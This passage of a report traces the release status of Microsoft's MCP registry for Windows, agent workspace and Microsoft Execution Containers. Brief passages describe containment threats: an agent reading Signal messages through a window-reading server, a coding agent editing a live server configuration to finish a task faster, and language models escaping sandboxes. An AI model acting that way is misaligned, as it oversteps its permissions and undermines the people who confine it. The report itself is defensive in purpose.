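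Whittaker's objection applies to some connectors in the MCP registry more than others. The limits on contained servers should stop an ordinary connector from opening a Signal conversation. But one of the built-in servers Origin found is called WindowUnderstandingMcpServer. If it can read the text in any window, an agent could use it to read Signal messages without breaking Signal's encryption.

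## How much has been released?

There is no firm evidence that ordinary Windows users can turn the registry on. In March 2026 a moderator on Microsoft's support forum wrote that its command-line tool was available only to Windows Insiders. Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), the company's newer containment system, went on general release in October 2026.

| Feature | Announced | Private preview | Public preview | General release |
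|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP support and the registry | 19 May 2025 | Planned for the months after the announcement | Announced 18 November 2025; in a test build from 5 December | Unconfirmed; Insiders only in March 2026 |
| File Explorer and System Settings connectors | 18 November 2025 | – | In a test build from 5 December 2025 | Unconfirmed |
| Agent workspace | October 2025 | Announced 18 November 2025 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
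| MXC | 2 June 2026 | – | Early preview from June 2026 | 7 October 2026 |

### From private to public preview

In May 2025, Microsoft planned a private preview that would require developers to turn on Windows' developer mode, a setting for installing and testing unfinished apps.

Microsoft announced the public preview at Ignite, its yearly conference for business customers, before all of the software was available. It pointed developers to the documentation and said the platform capabilities were "coming soon". In another post that day, it described agent connectors as "now in preview" but also listed them among features "coming soon in preview".

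A November test build, 26220.7262, added the setting that turns on experimental agentic features, according to Thurrott's *New Dev and Beta Build Enables New Agentic Features*. Microsoft's instructions for registering a server by hand require that build or a later one, so odr.exe may have been in place by then. The public preview followed on 5 December in build 26220.7344, according to Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26220.7344* (2025). This build included the File Explorer and System Settings connectors.

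Developer mode was required to join the private preview, but in the public preview it became a way to relax the security requirements. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) describes two security policies. Under the default policy, agents see only servers that are properly packaged and signed and that Windows can isolate. In developer mode, a programmer can choose a bypass policy and run servers that don't meet all of these requirements.

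### What testers needed

To try the December preview, a user had to:

- join the Windows Insider Program and choose its Dev or Beta channel;
- install build 26220.7344 or later;
- turn on the Windows Update option to get the latest updates as soon as they are available;
- have an administrator turn on the experimental agentic features.

Even then, the feature might not have appeared immediately, because Microsoft was rolling it out gradually.

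Microsoft's support page gives the build number as 26100.7344 instead. Numbers beginning with 26100 belong to Windows 11 version 24H2, but Microsoft calls these "preview builds" on the same page. The number is therefore more likely a mistake or a reference to another test version than a sign that the feature had reached ordinary PCs.

Reports also differ on the hardware required. Thurrott's *New Windows 11 Insider Build Brings File Explorer and Settings Connectors* described both connectors as live for Insiders with Copilot+ PCs, a class of Windows computers with a dedicated AI processor. According to Winaero's *Windows 11 Build 26220.7344 (Dev/Beta) Introduces Model Context Protocol*, the Settings connector required a Copilot+ PC, but the File Explorer connector needed one only for natural-language searches. Microsoft's Ignite post supports Winaero on the File Explorer connector. The registry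 doesn't seem to have needed special hardware, since *Getting Started with MCP on Windows* listed it among the features that would be available more widely.

### The last firm evidence

On 5 March 2026, Arrieta Dominguez (2026) asked on Microsoft's forum, in *Why On Demand Agentic Registry is unable for non Copilot+ PCs?*, why odr.exe was missing from a PC that wasn't a Copilot+ model. A moderator labelled "Microsoft External Staff" replied the next day that odr.exe was a built-in system component but was available only in Insider builds and "not yet released to the public version".

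The moderator's forum reply addressed availability directly, but it carries less weight than a product announcement, and the moderator was still waiting to hear which version of Windows the user had. The reply does fit Microsoft's documentation. In June 2026, Microsoft's page on odr.exe still carried a notice that the product might change substantially before its commercial release. The notice is weaker evidence than the reply, because companies sometimes leave such notices up after a release.

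Whether Microsoft has since released, delayed, renamed or withdrawn the registry remains open.

### Agent workspace and personal folders

Agent workspace has had its own release schedule. Connectors give agents functions to call, but many programs don't have a connector. In an agent workspace, an agent can operate those programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The agent has its own desktop, so the user can keep working. Microsoft's first example of an agent using a workspace was Copilot Actions, an experimental feature of its Copilot assistant.

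Microsoft described the workspace in October 2025, then announced a private preview on 18 November, the same day as the registry's public preview. The support page is less clear about the workspace's status. An editor's note reports a gradual rollout to Insiders in November, while the main text describes a private preview "in a release coming soon".

Registered connectors also run in the agent workspace by default, according to Microsoft's support page, or in an agent session, according to its developer documentation. These descriptions are compatible because the first version of the workspace runs in a separate Windows session. A connector that only answers tool calls can use the separate account and session without needing a desktop.

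By default, an agent in the workspace can use any app installed for everyone on the PC. To limit this, the user has to install apps only for particular accounts. In the preview, the PC also wouldn't sleep while Copilot had an active conversation. A user who tried to shut it down might see a warning that someone else was still using it, presumably because Windows counted the agent's account as another person.

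At Ignite, Microsoft promised that Windows would prompt users for consent the first time an agent tried to access files. The December build added this prompt for the six personal folders and separate settings for each agent. The support page still includes advice from before that change, which is to limit access to the folders by turning off the experimental features altogether.

### Who has used the registry?

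At Ignite, Microsoft described four products that used MCP on Windows. Three were agents that used the File Explorer connector. Microsoft 365 Copilot found receipts for an expense report, Claude gathered documents for a project summary, and Manus, a general-purpose agent, built a website from files on the PC. Only the fourth, Dropbox Dash, offered its own content to other companies' agents.

Microsoft's descriptions cover what the system was meant to do but include no user numbers. There is little sign that apps other than Dropbox Dash have added connectors. In March 2026, Origin's test PC had only the built-in servers and the researchers' own sample, though one PC is weak evidence about the wider market.

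Microsoft also gave developers Agent Launchers, a way to register whole agents so that users can find them. The MCP part of the registry instead helps agents find tools. Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26220.7522* (2025) explains that a developer registers an agent once, and users can then start it from several places, such as the Copilot box on the taskbar. Microsoft 365 Copilot was already using this system for two of its agents, Analyst and Researcher.

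### Microsoft Execution Containers

Microsoft announced MXC at its Build conference on 2 June 2026. A developer or administrator writes a policy that lists the files and network destinations a program may use. MXC enforces the policy while the program runs, and the program can't change it.

The October post *Microsoft Execution Containers* (MXC) gives the example of a coding agent that updates a website. The agent has to change the site's code and may have to read the live server's configuration to understand how the site works. It could break the site by changing the configuration to finish the task faster. With MXC, the developer can let the agent read the configuration but not edit it, and Windows should then block any attempted edit.

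The June preview offered two kinds of isolation, according to Microsoft:

- **Process isolation** runs code within the user's environment but restricts its access to files and network domains. It is fast, which suits coding agents that repeatedly write and run small programs.
- **Session isolation** runs the agent in a separate session under its own account, much as the registry does with contained servers. It suits longer tasks. The first version supported only non-interactive sessions, so it wasn't yet a replacement for an agent workspace in which an agent clicks through apps.

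Microsoft also planned to add micro-VMs, which are small virtual machines with stronger, hardware-backed isolation. Its stated reason was that research showed language models were developing the ability to escape from sandboxes. It planned to add Linux containers and support for agents on cloud PCs as well.

MXC became generally available on Windows 11 on 7 October 2026, according to Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Execution Containers GA* (2026) reported the release two days later. Some management features were still to come. Microsoft Entra, the company's identity system, would help distinguish an agent's activity from the user's. Agent 365, its product for managing agents, would let IT departments manage the containers on employees' PCs and monitor what agents did.

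Microsoft's *Build 2026* (2026) promised a preview of the Agent 365 integration for July. In October, Microsoft still described Agent 365's controls for local agents as coming soon. In late November, it still wrote on its main page for Windows agents that Entra "will help" to tell agents and people apart.

GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, had adopted process isolation by June. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, ran two of its main components in MXC, and the chipmaker NVIDIA was using MXC to build OpenShell, its software for always-on agents. OpenAI's David Wiesen described the company's work with MXC more cautiously, as a way to "explore new patterns" for running code safely. By October, Sina's *Windows要好好管AI了！微软正式发布MXC* (2026), a report on the general release, listed OpenAI's coding agent Codex with the other three. These examples show that important developers are interested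 in MXC, but not how many people run agents in it.

### How MXC differs from the registry

The registry lists tools and controls agents' access to them, while MXC limits what code can reach. Suppose an assistant needs to find a receipt on a PC. It can use the registry to find the File Explorer connector and, if the user agrees, call its search tool. MXC has no catalogue of tools, so the assistant's developer has to supply the search program. MXC can then restrict that program to a folder of receipts and block its internet access.

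MXC can also isolate software that isn't in the registry. Microsoft says developers can use it for a single tool, a plugin or an entire agent. An AI app that starts its own unregistered MCP server could run the server in a container, which would reduce the risk from it. But this works only if the developer uses MXC or a company requires it. The user still wouldn't have one list of all the servers on the PC.

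In principle, Windows could use the registry to find a server and MXC to restrict it. Microsoft didn't mention MCP in its June security post, so it is unclear whether the company plans to do this.

### A change of emphasis

In May 2026, Microsoft's main web page on Windows agents, *The secure, open platform for AI and agents*, still led with native MCP support and agent workspace. By 25 November, the page featured MXC and six partner demonstrations and did not mention the MCP registry. One of the partners was Perplexity, whose app Microsoft had used to demonstrate the registry in May 2025.

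The registry is also missing from Microsoft's list of new Windows features at Build 2026. *Unmetered Intelligence* (Shrout, 2026), a September paper for the research firm Signal65, lists MXC in a table of Windows' agent features but not the registry. Microsoft commissioned the paper, and Shrout based the table on the Build announcements, so it isn't independent evidence of a change.

None of this proves that Microsoft has cancelled the registry. Companies often promote their newest products, and Microsoft's web pages are an unreliable guide to release status. In July 2026, seven months after the registry's public preview began, Microsoft still promised on its main agent page that the preview would arrive "in the coming weeks".

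The shift may also reflect the kinds of agents developers were building. Copilot CLI, Codex and OpenClaw can write code or run commands themselves, so they depend less on a list of ready-made tools. For such agents, limiting access to files and networks is more urgent.
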